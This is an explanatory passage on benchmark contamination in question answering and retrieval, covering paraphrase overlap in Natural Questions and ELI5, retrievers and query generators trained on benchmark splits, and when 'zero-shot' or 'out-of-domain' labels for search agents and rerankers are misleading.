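A new question can be new in different ways. Liu, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering*, broke each question into its question word, its verb, any entities with a Wikipedia page, and other details. If S(q) is the set of parts of a test question q, there are three possibilities:

- Overlap: S(q) ⊆ S(q′) for some training question q′, so one training question contains every part.
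- Compositional: every part of q occurs somewhere in the training split, but no single training question contains them all.
- Novel entity: q names at least one entity that no training question mentions.

The question "When is the next scandal episode coming out" is compositional. The training split has a similar question about the series Fairy Tail, but not this one. The question "Who wrote the song the glory of love" contains a novel entity.

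A program sorted the questions into groups, and four expert annotators checked the results. This left 837 overlapping, 1,105 compositional and 597 novel-entity questions from Natural Questions, about 70% of the test set. FiD's overall score is slightly higher here than in the earlier comparison.

| System | Whole test | Overlap | Compositional | Novel entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 53.1% | 78.9% | 40.0% | 47.7% |
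| RAG | 44.5% | 75.8% | 30.4% | 37.7% |
| DPR with reader | 41.3% | 71.3% | 25.9% | 33.8% |
| T5-11B | 36.6% | 81.5% | 17.5% | 12.6% |
| BART | 26.5% | 76.3% | 5.9% | 3.4% |

The open-book systems did better with unfamiliar names than with new combinations, and the closed-book models did the reverse. A system with access to Wikipedia can look up a name it has never encountered. Liu and colleagues took 100 questions and replaced the unfamiliar entity with a familiar one in the question and the passages. FiD gave the same answer in 73 cases, so unfamiliar names were not its main problem. New combinations are harder because the retriever often finds passages on the right subject with the wrong details. When asked how many farmers there are in the USA, one model answered 2.2 million, which was the number of farms. T5-11B often reused answers from its training data, which contained 63.2% of its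 answers to questions with new combinations.

Liu and colleagues also scored DPR's retriever without a reader. Its top 20 passages contained an answer for 89.5% of overlapping questions, 74.7% of compositional ones and 75.4% of those with a novel entity. A language model using this retriever would receive better passages for the repeated questions, which would raise its score even if it had never trained on Natural Questions.

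Difficulty could again explain some of this gap. Liu and colleagues found that questions in all three groups followed about equally common templates, such as "who plays [entity] in [entity]", which rules out template frequency as the explanation. The fame of the subject could still matter. To isolate the effect of repetition, researchers would have to train the same retriever with and without the duplicates and compare the results.

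### Paraphrases in ELI5

Fan and colleagues filtered ELI5 using TF-IDF, which missed paraphrases with different wording. For example, the development question "How is information retained in solid-state memory devices after power is turned off?" has the same meaning as the training question "How do electronics keep memory after you take all power sources away?"

Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, measured how many such pairs remained. They used the version of ELI5 in KILT, a collection of benchmarks that require factual knowledge. This version has 272,634 training questions and 1,507 development questions. For each of 300 development questions, they used a dense retriever to find the seven most similar training questions. Three crowd workers then rated each pair as unrelated, similar in topic or approximately the same question, and the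 majority rating determined the label.

Of the 300 development questions, 81% had at least one paraphrase among the seven training questions compared with each. This figure comes from a sample of KILT's development split and doesn't directly measure overlap in the test split, though people often quote it as the overlap in ELI5. It also counts questions rather than pairs; the workers rated 39.5% of the pairs as paraphrases. Their agreement was modest, with a kappa of 0.29. An automatic paraphrase classifier found a match for 43.6% of the full development split, although Krishna and colleagues noticed that it often missed paraphrases with very different wording.

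A later count, in *CREPE* (2022), was much lower. The paper, which introduced a dataset of questions with false assumptions, compares each of 104 ELI5 development questions with the seven closest training questions, again from the same retriever. On its stricter four-point scale, only 23.1% had a paraphrase among those seven. Another 31.7% had a match with a similar intention but a different meaning or assumption. For example, one question assumes that transfused red blood cells carry DNA, while the closest training question asks only how a transfusion changes the DNA in blood.

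The two groups total 54.8%, still far below 81%, so the stricter definition explains only part of the difference. Rating errors may explain some of the rest, because each question had seven chances to match and one mistaken "same question" rating was enough to count it as repeated. Mahapatra, Blagojevic and colleagues (2021), in *New Methods & Metrics for LFQA tasks*, compared the questions' vectors and also found considerable overlap, but less than Krishna and colleagues had. All of these checks found repeats that the TF-IDF filter had missed, but their counts differ.

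The effect of overlap on ELI5 scores is harder to determine. When a classifier identified the overlapping questions, Krishna and colleagues' system scored 24.6 ROUGE-L on them and 24.2 on the rest. When crowd workers identified them, it scored 24.3 and 24.8. ROUGE-L, which scores an answer by the longest sequence of words it shares with a reference answer, is too crude to show whether overlap helps. An answer that only repeated the question five times scored 20.0, higher than RAG's 16.1.

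Two other results suggest that the overlap matters. A program that returned the longest answer to any of the seven closest training questions scored 21.1, which also beat RAG. When Krishna and colleagues gave their own system random passages instead of the retrieved ones, its score fell only from 24.4 to 24.2. They attributed this partly to the overlap, since a model that has already learned an answer depends little on a passage.

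### Evidence from newer models

Researchers still train on the same splits. *Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code* (2026) describes a search agent, a language model that decides when and what to search. Its training set combines 169,615 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and its tests include the Natural Questions test split. The paper describes this as the usual practice for search agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. Such agents have therefore trained on paraphrases of about a third of the Natural Questions test questions. Their TriviaQA scores do not have this advantage, because the training set does not include TriviaQA's training split.

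*ReSeek* (2025) uses the same two training splits but adds FictionalHot, a test set in an invented world with its own collection of documents. Search-R1, an earlier agent trained on the same mix, scored 39.3% on Natural Questions and 3.4% on FictionalHot. Repeated questions cannot account for all of this drop. The model also can't use facts from pre-training to answer questions about an invented world, and Search-R1 scored 61.0% on TriviaQA without training on that benchmark's training split.

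Researchers in other fields have also scored familiar and unfamiliar questions separately. *From Small to Large* (2026) sorts medical exam questions by whether a model can reconstruct them, since reconstruction suggests memorisation. On average, twelve models scored higher on the questions they could reconstruct, by 7.4 points with answer options and 14.5 points without them. These gaps are much smaller than the 61 points in the 2020 comparison, but Lewis and colleagues looked for paraphrases in a known training split, while the medical study infers familiarity from each model's output. The medical study also finds that larger models beat smaller ones from the same provider mainly on less familiar questions, though it treats this as supporting evidence only.

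Some researchers test for memorisation by rewording the test questions and checking whether scores fall. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), two 7-billion-parameter models did worse on reworded school science questions. They may have memorised the originals, or they may be sensitive to wording in general. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) supports the second explanation for at least some errors. It found that models often answered a paraphrase correctly after failing on the original wording, which memorisation of the original cannot explain.

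Overlap also occurs in datasets whose questions were not written by search users. The short stories and questions in bAbI were generated by a program, which repeats itself because it has a limited stock of templates. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that 23.2% of the test items in one bAbI task were also in its training set. In another task, 80.2% of test items had the same question and the same relevant sentences as a training item. Removing exact copies would fix the first of these cases, but *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that paraphrases, discussions and synthetic data can still lead a model to the right answer. The three benchmarks from 2020, for example, had no exact copies to remove.

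### Are repeated questions realistic?

A reasonable objection to removing the repeats is that real users repeat one another, so the test would become less like real use. Natural Questions contains only queries that several people had entered, and a search engine that failed on common questions would be of little use. Lewis and colleagues also counted recalling a training question as an ability that a good system should have, and pointed out that lookup programs need very little memory.

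A correct answer to a repeated question mainly shows recall, although repeats may well be realistic. The proportion of repeats in a benchmark also depends on the size of its training split and how its makers divided the data, so it may differ from the proportion a particular service will encounter. Stored answers also go out of date. One repeated question in Natural Questions is who has scored the most Premier League goals, and its answer, Alan Shearer, will be wrong once another player passes him.

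Repeated questions are a more serious problem for zero-shot comparisons, because they help only systems that have a component trained on the training split. Suppose a system with no such component answers 41% of the questions in every group correctly. It would match FiD on new questions but score ten points lower overall. Someone who reads only the totals would conclude that FiD is better at answering questions in general.

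Researchers can avoid this by reporting repeated and new questions separately, using the annotations Lewis and colleagues released, or by filtering the test, as DeepMind did for GopherCite. A company with a large log of its users' questions and answers may still care most about the combined score, if its log covers new questions about as well as the training split covers the test.

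## Auxiliary models trained on the benchmark's training data

A system has training-split exposure when any of its parts was trained on the benchmark's training split but not on its test questions. In systems called zero-shot, the exposed part is typically an auxiliary model.

### How a training split enters a system

Benchmark training data enters a system most directly through the retriever. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022) introduced E5, a dense retriever that many later systems use, in *Text Embeddings by Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Pre-training*. They pre-trained it on about 270 million text pairs from the web, such as Reddit posts with their comments, then fine-tuned it on MS MARCO, Natural Questions and a set of sentence pairs for natural language inference. They described their scores on MS MARCO and Natural Questions as in-domain. A language model that searches with this version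 of E5 gets its passages from a retriever trained on Natural Questions, as does one that uses DPR.

Rerankers can bring in a training split the same way. The baselines in *PROMPTAGATOR* (Dai, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) include monoT5, a reranker trained on about 500,000 MS MARCO queries. monoT5's scores on MS MARCO are therefore not zero-shot, though its scores on other datasets may be. A language model can also pass the whole question to another question answering system. The model in *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) can call such a system, which was fine-tuned on Natural Questions.

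Other auxiliary models are used before the test, during data preparation or training. Several query generators in the comparison by Dai and colleagues were themselves trained on MS MARCO. To filter out bad generated questions, earlier researchers typically used a separate question answering model, trained on existing datasets, and kept a question only if that model's answer agreed with the source passage. For the Natural Questions and MS MARCO part of E5's training, Wang and colleagues used passage scores from a reranker, which served as a teacher, as well as the human labels. Through such scores, a student model can learn what its teacher learned from a benchmark without training on the benchmark's labels.

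Rewards can also expose a search agent to benchmark data. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) rewarded the agent when its final answer exactly matched the reference answer, and used no reward model. *OASES* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added a reward for each search. After every search, an evaluator answers the question from what the agent has found so far, and the agent's reward is the improvement in that answer's score. The evaluator also trains on the reference answers. It shares its parameters with the agent, so it adds no hidden exposure, but a separate evaluator could pass information from a benchmark to an agent that had never trained on it.

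Finally, benchmark data can influence a system through the choice of settings. Dai and colleagues kept an artificial query only if a first version of their retriever ranked the query's source passage among the top K, and they chose K = 1 because it worked best on MS MARCO. A single number can hold very little information about a benchmark, far less than a retriever with a hundred million parameters or more can learn from it.

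### The argument against the label

In *R1-Searcher*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach language models to search Wikipedia while they reason. Their 8,148 main training questions came from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, two datasets whose questions require several facts. In *Am I on the Right Track?*, Tian, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested the resulting search agent on the 3,610 test questions of Natural Questions. They called this an out-of-domain evaluation because R1-Searcher had not been trained on that dataset, but one of the retrievers they used, E5, had been trained on it.

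They also tested Search-R1, the agent that Jin and colleagues had trained on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Both agents started from a 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5 and read the top three passages from each search. The table gives exact match scores.

| Retrieval | Search-R1 | R1-Searcher |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 33.9% | 20.9% |
| BM25, reranked by monoT5 | 38.7% | 23.1% |
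| E5 | 48.4% | 30.8% |

The case against calling R1-Searcher's 30.8% out-of-domain rests on four premises:

1. An out-of-domain or zero-shot result credits a system's performance to generalisation without training data from the target benchmark.
2. An auxiliary model in the system had such training data.
3. That model's output affects the answers.
4. The benchmark's training split is informative about its test.

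If all four are true, some of the score may come from the target's own training data, so the score cannot all be attributed to generalisation. The argument does not establish how much of the score is affected, which could be ten points or a fraction of one.

**"Zero-shot describes only the language model."** This objection rejects the first premise, and it accurately describes R1-Searcher, whose language model did not use Natural Questions in its search training. But the 30.8% score measures the language model and its retriever together, and the same model scored 20.9% when BM25 did the searching. Supporting a claim about the language model alone requires a comparison in which only the language model changes.

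Jin and colleagues gave every retrieval method in their comparison the same retriever (E5), the same copy of Wikipedia and three passages per search. On TriviaQA, Search-R1 scored 63.8% and a plain system that searches once scored 58.5%. Both systems used E5, so access to it cannot by itself explain the difference.

However, the effect of a shared retriever cancels out only if it helps every system equally. Replacing BM25 with E5 added 14.5 points to Search-R1 and 9.9 to R1-Searcher. Part of the difference may be because Search-R1 was trained with E5 and R1-Searcher with another retriever. Regardless of the cause, an agent that makes better use of a retriever exposed to the benchmark also gains more from that exposure. Some of the systems in Jin and colleagues' comparison had no retriever. A model trained on the same questions without search scored 29.7% on Natural Questions, compared with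 48.0% for Search-R1. Jin and colleagues attributed the gap to access to external knowledge, but that access came through E5, which was trained on the same benchmark.

**"The auxiliary model mostly learned other things."** The second premise may be true but unimportant if the target's data were a tiny part of the training. E5 was pre-trained on 270 million pairs, and Natural Questions later supplied tens of thousands of questions. But the number of examples is a poor guide to their effect. DPR, for example, overtook BM25 with just 1,000 training questions. Wang and colleagues reported E5's scores before and after fine-tuning, which allows a more direct check. These are nDCG@10 scores for the base-sized model, multiplied by 100.

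| Test | In the fine-tuning data? | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Yes | 39.0 | 60.0 | +21.0 |
| MS MARCO | Yes | 26.0 | 43.1 | +17.1 |
| TREC-COVID (Covid-19 research) | No | 61.0 | 79.6 | +18.6 |
| HotpotQA | No | 52.4 | 62.2 | +9.8 |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | No | 63.4 | 58.2 | −5.2 |
| Average of all 13 tests not in the data | No | 44.5 | 48.3 | +3.8 |

Fine-tuning raised E5's scores by an average of 19 points on the two datasets in the training mix, five times as much as on the others. This is consistent with a large effect of exposure but does not prove one. Scores rose almost as much on TREC-COVID, which was not in the mix, as on Natural Questions, so fine-tuning also taught E5 something general about matching queries to passages. MS MARCO may have taught it much of what it needed for Natural Questions. Ren and colleagues trained a retriever separately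 on each of these two datasets, and it scored about 10 points higher on Natural Questions when trained on that dataset, though they used a different measure. Roughly half of E5's 21-point gain on Natural Questions might therefore remain without that dataset in the mix, but the exact share can't be determined from these figures.

**"The agent rewrites the question before searching."** In an example that Tian and colleagues print, Search-R1's first query is the benchmark question word for word, "who will take the throne after the queen dies". If an agent always sent E5 short keyword queries instead, what E5 had learned from full questions might be of little use, and the third premise would be weaker. One example does not show how often agents search with the full question. The agents can also answer some questions without searching, and for those the retriever makes no difference. But the table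 above leaves little doubt that retrieval affects the answers overall. With E5, Search-R1 also averaged 2.0 rounds of reasoning and searching instead of 2.5.

Whether exposure to a benchmark's training data helps a model on the test questions depends on the benchmark. For Natural Questions, the claim that it helps is easy to defend, because about a third of the test questions paraphrase a training question. The others still come from the same search engine and went through the same annotation, so a retriever can learn which kind of Wikipedia passage usually counts as the right one. Exposure might hardly matter on a benchmark whose makers had deliberately separated the two splits by subject and style.

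For R1-Searcher on Natural Questions with E5, all four premises hold. "Out-of-domain" correctly describes the agent's own training but is misleading when applied to the score. The 9.9-point gap between BM25 and E5 does not measure the effect of E5's exposure to Natural Questions, though, because E5 would probably be the better retriever even without that training.

### Toolformer and its question answering tool

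Schick and colleagues noticed that one of their tools was exposed and switched it off for the tests where this mattered most. Toolformer began as GPT-J, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters. They taught it to use a question answering system, a BM25 search of Wikipedia, a calculator, a translator and a calendar, without human labels for when to use them:

1. GPT-J reads ordinary web text and proposes places where a call to a tool might help. Before a statement of the Nile's length, for example, it might insert the question "What is the approximate length of the Nile?"
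2. The tool runs and returns a result.
3. The call stays in the text only if it makes the next words easier to predict:

   L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

L⁺ is GPT-J's prediction error on the following words when it has the call and its result. L⁻ is the lower of its errors with no call and with the call but no result. The threshold τ differs between tools. GPT-J then trains on the text with the remaining calls in place.

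Toolformer's question answering tool was Atlas, a language model with its own retriever, fine-tuned on Natural Questions. The tests were zero-shot only in the sense that the prompts contained no examples. Schick and colleagues disabled Atlas for WebQuestions, Natural Questions and TriviaQA because it would have made the tasks "trivial". Toolformer used Wikipedia search for 99.3% of these questions.

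LAMA asks a model to complete a statement that is missing a fact, such as a place or a date. Because the statements come from Wikipedia, Schick and colleagues instead disabled the Wikipedia search and left Atlas on for this benchmark. Toolformer called Atlas in 98.1% of cases. The last three columns below cover parts of LAMA. An answer counted as correct if it appeared in the model's first 20 words on the question answering benchmarks, or its first five on LAMA.

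| Model | WebQuestions | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | SQuAD (LAMA) | Google-RE (LAMA) | T-REx (LAMA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 18.5 | 12.8 | 43.9 | 17.8 | 4.9 | 31.9 |
| GPT-J, trained on the same text without calls | 18.4 | 12.2 | 45.6 | 19.2 | 5.6 | 33.2 |
| Toolformer, all tools off | 18.9 | 12.6 | 46.7 | 22.1 | 6.3 | 34.9 |
| Toolformer | 26.3 | 17.7 | 48.8 | 33.8 | 11.5 | 53.5 |
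| GPT-3 | 29.0 | 22.6 | 65.9 | 26.8 | 7.0 | 39.8 |

Toolformer beat GPT-3, a model about 25 times its size, on all three parts of LAMA when it had Atlas, but lost to GPT-3 on all three question answering benchmarks when it didn't. The two sets of tests differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that a good answering tool can help a lot.

The LAMA result involves task exposure, meaning training on the same kind of task from other datasets. It does not involve training-split exposure, because Natural Questions is a different dataset from LAMA. Toolformer consulted a system trained on labelled factual questions for nearly every item, while GPT-3 had no such help. The result is good evidence that a language model can learn to get facts from another system, which was what the experiment was meant to test, but it is little evidence of how many facts the model can supply on its own.

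The 98.1% rate comes from a setting in which Toolformer made a call whenever the marker that starts one was among the ten most likely next tokens. With this setting, it scored 53.5 on T-REx. When it made a call only if the marker was the single most likely token, it called a tool for 40.3% of the T-REx items and scored 47.8. With no calls, it scored 34.9. An auxiliary model can therefore have a large effect even when the system uses it for less than half the items.

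Toolformer had trained on text that contained Atlas's answers, so switching Atlas off did not remove all of its influence. The second and third rows of the table give a rough indication of what remained. Both models trained on web text from the same source, but only Toolformer's text included the tool calls and results. With the tools off, Toolformer scored higher than the other model by 0.4 points on Natural Questions, 0.5 on WebQuestions and 1.1 on TriviaQA. It still scored slightly lower than the original GPT-J on Natural Questions.

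Such small differences are to be expected, because a call survived the filter only if its result helped to predict the text that followed. Atlas was therefore often supplying a fact that already came next in the text. For the length of the Nile, for example, it returned 6,853 km, and the text continued with 6,853 kilometres. The differences on LAMA were somewhat larger, between 0.7 and 2.9 points, but they reflect the results of all five tools. To isolate Atlas's effect, researchers would have to train another Toolformer without calls to it.

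Disabling the tool thus seems to have worked for the three question answering benchmarks. It worked because Toolformer could run without Atlas and because Atlas's outputs contributed little to the training data. A query generator differs in that it produces the training data itself.

### Promptagator and its query generator

Promptagator trains a separate retriever for each dataset in BEIR from no more than eight labelled examples. Dai and colleagues put the examples in a prompt and had FLAN, the instruction-tuned model described earlier, write eight queries per passage for up to a million of the dataset's passages. They trained a small retriever on these query-passage pairs, removed the queries for which it failed to retrieve the original passage, and trained it again on the rest.

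Dai and colleagues took the examples from the development split where one existed. Some BEIR datasets have only a test split, so the examples for those datasets came from the test split. To avoid an unfair advantage, they proposed counting those examples as failures even when the retriever found the right passage.

FLAN was a less visible source of exposure. It had been trained on Natural Questions and on Quora, a dataset of duplicate questions, and both are in BEIR. Dai and colleagues noted that FLAN had learned to answer the questions in Natural Questions, not to match them with passages, and had not been trained to write queries from such datasets. Its exposure was therefore less direct than E5's, but training on thousands of real search questions still teaches a model what they look like, which helps it imitate them.

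To deal with the problem, Dai and colleagues left Natural Questions and Quora out of their main results, along with MS MARCO, which most rival systems had trained on. They also trained a second FLAN by the same recipe without Natural Questions and Quora, and rebuilt the retrievers with it. Average nDCG@10 over 11 datasets fell from 48.5 to 47.0.

Those 1.5 points measure how much FLAN's training on Natural Questions and Quora helped with other tests, such as fact-checking and finding counter-arguments, because neither is among the 11 datasets. The benefit on Natural Questions itself could be much larger. To measure it, researchers would have to use both versions of FLAN to write queries for Natural Questions and compare the resulting retrievers on its test split.

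Another of their experiments suggests why the effect might be larger there. They fine-tuned a different query generator, T5, on Natural Questions and used it in the same pipeline, where it did much worse than FLAN on the other datasets. For ArguAna, where each query is an argument and the task is to find a counter-argument, it wrote mostly questions. Writing questions in the style of Natural Questions hurts performance on ArguAna but would presumably help on Natural Questions itself.

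The ablation is also limited because it compares only one model of each kind, and the second FLAN had less training data as well as different data. The effect varied between datasets, with the score falling by 3.2 points on FiQA, a set of financial questions, and rising by 0.3 on NFCorpus, a medical dataset.

Dai and colleagues concluded that Promptagator still beat earlier retrievers when retrained without the two datasets, averaging 47.0 against 46.6 for the best of them, SPLADE v2. The lead is smaller than it looks, because the ablation's averages for both the original and retrained versions use a better prompt for one dataset, Climate-FEVER, than the main results do. In the main results, the poorer prompt lowered the original version's score by 7.2 points on that dataset and its average by 0.65. If it lowered the retrained version's average as much, that average would be about 46.3, just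 below SPLADE v2. The 1.5-point effect on unrelated tests is modest, but it is about as large as the original version's lead over SPLADE v2.

### "Out-of-domain" results for search agents

Search agents have made this question more pressing, because their developers routinely divide results into in-domain and out-of-domain based on the agent's training data. A benchmark that is out-of-domain for the agent may still be in-domain for its retriever, depending on which retriever, and sometimes which version, the agent used.

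Jin and colleagues tested Search-R1 on seven benchmarks. They marked Natural Questions and HotpotQA as in-domain, and TriviaQA, PopQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle as out-of-domain. None of the five out-of-domain benchmarks is in the fine-tuning data that Wang and colleagues listed for the original E5, so with that version of E5, the out-of-domain labels hold for both the agent and the fine-tuning of its retriever. With the same retriever, the out-of-domain label is wrong for R1-Searcher on Natural Questions.

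The answer depends on which E5 model the agent used, so a paper that reports only "E5" doesn't give enough information. The appendix of *Multilingual E5 Text Embeddings* (2024) lists Natural Questions, TriviaQA, HotpotQA, ELI5 and MS MARCO among the fine-tuning datasets of a later, multilingual E5. If an agent searched with that model, TriviaQA would not be out-of-domain for the whole system.

The English versions may differ too. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent*, measured an nDCG@10 of 0.810 on FEVER for a later release, e5-base-v2. The 2022 model of the same size had scored 0.582 in an earlier test. The set-ups were not identical, but that does not explain the rise, since BM25 scored lower in the later test (0.504) than in the earlier one (0.753). The newer release may have trained on different data, possibly including FEVER or something like it, but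 the higher score is only a reason to check the training data, not proof of what it contained.

Song and colleagues used BGE-large-en-v1.5 as the retriever for R1-Searcher's original results, although Tian and colleagues wrote that the original papers on both agents used E5. Song and colleagues classed HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA as in-domain and MuSiQue and Bamboogle as out-of-domain. Whether those labels hold for the whole system depends on BGE's training data. For some of the Bamboogle tests, the team used Google's web search instead, and outsiders can't list everything that has shaped Google's ranking.

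The comparison by Song and colleagues also has a "Zero-Shot" category, which contains language models that answer directly and ones that first read passages from a single search. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, got 40.4% right by itself and 45.0% with the passages, as graded by another language model. Both setups are zero-shot in the prompt-only sense, but the second also depends on a retriever's training.

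Newer agents have more parts. In *Beyond the limitation of a single query*, Zhao, Yu and Xu (2025) trained an agent that sends several versions of each query at once. A second language model, called the squeezer, condenses the results before the agent reads them. They trained the agent on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, searched with E5, and used the same labels as Jin and colleagues. Their agent beat the strongest competing methods by an average of 5.2 points on the out-of-domain benchmarks and 3.0 on the in-domain ones. They concluded that its way of searching transfers to unfamiliar questions.

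That may be right, but the labels describe the training of only one of the three models involved. Search-R1, one of the competing systems, has no squeezer, so some of the gain on unfamiliar questions could come from having a capable second model read the passages. In that case, the squeezer's training data would matter as much as the agent's.

A milder concern is that the out-of-domain benchmarks 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue test a skill that an agent trained on HotpotQA has already practised. All three require a system to combine several facts from Wikipedia. Under the strict rule that Wei and colleagues applied to FLAN, which holds out whole types of task, these results would not count as zero-shot even with an unexposed retriever.

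### Separating exposure from quality

Replacing the trained retriever, E5, with BM25 shows how much the retriever matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of exposure to the benchmark's training data. E5 differs from BM25 in almost every respect. It recognises synonyms, has gone through large-scale pre-training and was trained on several datasets. Any drop in score with BM25 therefore combines the effect of removing the exposure with the effect of using a generally weaker retriever.

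A clean control is a retriever of the same design that has trained without the target. Call the system's score S_exposed with the original retriever, S_control with this one and S_BM25 with BM25. The drop then splits into two parts:

S_exposed − S_BM25 = (S_exposed − S_control) + (S_control − S_BM25)

The first bracket measures the exposure and the second the difference in quality. To make the split meaningful, researchers would have to keep everything else the same:

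1. Start both retrievers from the same pre-trained model.
2. Fine-tune one on the usual mix. For the other, replace the target's training examples with an equal number from another dataset. Remove near-copies of the target's questions from the replacement, since large query collections such as MS MARCO can contain them.
3. Apply the same rule to any teacher, filter or query generator used in training, and choose settings without the target's development split.
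4. If the agent learned to search with one of the retrievers, train a separate copy of the agent with each.
5. Repeat the training with different random starting points, so that chance differences do not pass for exposure.
6. Score repeated and new questions separately, and include a benchmark on which neither retriever has trained.

The following numbers are invented to show how the results would be read. A third of the target's test questions repeat training questions.

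| Retriever (invented scores) | Target, all questions | Repeated questions | New questions | Unrelated benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 30% | 36% | 27% | 28% |
| Control, trained without the target | 38% | 40% | 37% | 34% |
| Exposed, trained with the target | 43% | 50% | 39.5% | 35% |

The BM25 test alone would suggest an effect of 13 points. The control shows that 8 of those points come from having a better retriever and 5 from the target's training data. On the unrelated benchmark, the exposed retriever is only 1 point better than the control, so most of the 5 points are specific to the target. Repeated questions make up a third of the test and gain 10 points, so they contribute 3.3 of the 5 points. The other 1.7 come from new questions, for which the retriever has learned the benchmark's style or subject matter but not the answer to the same question.

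The same design can check whether giving two agents the same retriever makes their comparison fair. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an older agent scores 35% with the control retriever and 37% with the exposed one. The agent in the table then leads by 3 points with the control and by 6 with the exposed retriever. Half of the 6-point lead depends on exposure, even though both agents use the same retriever in each comparison.

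Many research groups could run this control for a retriever. Wang and colleagues pre-trained E5 on 16 to 64 graphics processors for one or two days, but they fine-tuned it on only eight. A group that started from the pre-trained version would need to repeat only the fine-tuning. The experiments with real systems described so far come close to this design but don't match it. Ren and colleagues trained the same retriever with and without the target, but on datasets of different sizes. Dai and colleagues retrained a model far larger than E5 but measured the effect on other benchmarks.

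Researchers cannot build a matched version of a retriever when a company keeps its training data or code private. They can instead look for an unexposed retriever of similar quality. One candidate is the system of Yang, Han and colleagues, in which a language model adds useful search terms to the passages and the query, and BM25 does the search. No part of the retriever is trained on relevance labels. On Natural Questions it scored an nDCG@10 of 0.592, compared with 0.584 for e5-base-v2 and 0.292 for plain BM25.

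If an agent did equally well with this retriever, that would show that the result does not require a retriever trained on the target benchmark. If it did worse, the cause would be unclear, because the agent might have adapted to E5. This retriever also uses a language model, Qwen3.6, to choose search terms, and that model's training data may have included the benchmark.

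## Zero-shot retrieval when training queries resemble test queries

A retriever that never trained on a benchmark may still have trained on near-copies of its questions. People ask different search engines the same things, so queries from one search engine's log can match questions in a separately built benchmark. Under BEIR's definition, a retriever trained only on MS MARCO is zero-shot on every other dataset, even if that dataset shares many questions with MS MARCO.

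### Near-copies of TREC topics in search logs

In *How Train-Test Leakage Affects Zero-shot Retrieval*, Fröbe, Akiki and colleagues (2022) looked for such copies in three benchmarks from TREC, a series of retrieval evaluations organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A TREC topic has a short title, such as "lyme disease", a description, and a narrative explaining what counts as relevant. Robust04 has 250 topics and about 528,000 documents, mostly news. The Common Core tracks of 2017 and 2018 have 50 topics each and use articles from the New York Times and the Washington Post. Of their 100 topics, 75 are reused from Robust04.

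Fröbe and colleagues compared these topics with 367,013 queries from MS MARCO and 10 million from ORCAS, a log of searches and the results people clicked:

1. They used Sentence-BERT, a model that gives paraphrases similar vectors, to encode every query. They did the same for each topic's title, its description and at least eight rewordings by expert searchers.
2. For each of these versions of a topic, they retrieved the 100 nearest queries.
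3. An annotator judged a sample of 100 pairs with a similarity above 0.8. The lowest cut-off at which 90% of the pairs were real matches was 0.91.
4. Two annotators checked up to five of the closest matches above the cut-off for each topic, 827 in all, and rejected 106 that were about something else.

After this check, 172 Robust04 topics (69%), 37 of the 50 Common Core 2017 topics (74%) and 38 of the 50 Common Core 2018 topics (76%) had at least one near-duplicate.

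"Near-duplicate" is used loosely here. Of the 721 confirmed queries, 187 differed from the topic's title only in word order or inflection, and 182 used synonyms. Another 228 added words that narrowed the subject, and 124 dropped words, which broadened it.

Most of the matches also came from ORCAS. Before the manual check, MS MARCO alone had a match above the cut-off for 53 Robust04 topics (21%) and for 7 and 9 topics in the two Common Core sets. The 69% figure therefore applies to a model trained on both sets of queries, but monoT5, the reranker with the best Robust04 result at the time, was trained only on MS MARCO.

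### What the near-copies did to scores

To measure the effect, Fröbe and colleagues built 72 training sets, covering three benchmarks, eight sizes from 500 to 64,000 queries, and three kinds of content:

- **No leakage:** random queries from MS MARCO and ORCAS, without near-duplicates of test topics.
- **Leakage from MS MARCO and ORCAS:** a fixed number of confirmed near-duplicates (500 for Robust04 and 100 for each Common Core track), topped up with random queries.
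- **Leakage from the test data:** the same number of queries taken from the test topics themselves, with their relevance labels, topped up in the same way.

Fröbe and colleagues trained five rerankers on every set, five times each with different random seeds, for a total of 1,800 training runs. They used cross-validation to choose the size of the training set. Each reranker reordered the top 100 documents from BM25. The table gives nDCG@10 without leakage and then with leakage from MS MARCO and ORCAS. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

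| Reranker | Robust04 | Common Core 2017 | Common Core 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KNRM | 0.194 → 0.214* | 0.316 → 0.343* | 0.201 → 0.256* |
| Duet | 0.201 → 0.198 | 0.374 → 0.373 | 0.285 → 0.301 |
| PACRR | 0.382 → 0.364* | 0.406 → 0.403 | 0.376 → 0.406 |
| monoBERT | 0.394 → 0.373* | 0.402 → 0.407 | 0.364 → 0.380 |
| monoT5 | 0.461 → 0.457 | 0.445 → 0.464 | 0.417 → 0.448 |
| Average change | −0.005 | +0.009 | +0.030 |

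On Robust04, four of the five rerankers did slightly worse after training on near-duplicates of the test topics. Fröbe and colleagues suggest that the age of the documents explains this. Some Robust04 articles date from 1989, whereas the MS MARCO pages come from a 2018 crawl, so learning which recent web page answers a query may do little to help a model find the right old newspaper article. Consistent with this explanation, the average gain is largest for the Washington Post articles, which date from 2012 to 2017. The Common Core 2017 topics all come from Robust04, so subject matter is unlikely to explain why the results on those two benchmarks differ.

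Some of the differences are probably noise. Fröbe and colleagues intended training on the test topics as an upper bound, but on Common Core 2018 all five rerankers scored higher with leakage from MS MARCO and ORCAS than with training on the test topics. Common Core 2018 has only 50 topics, so a few lucky rankings can move the average by a point or two.

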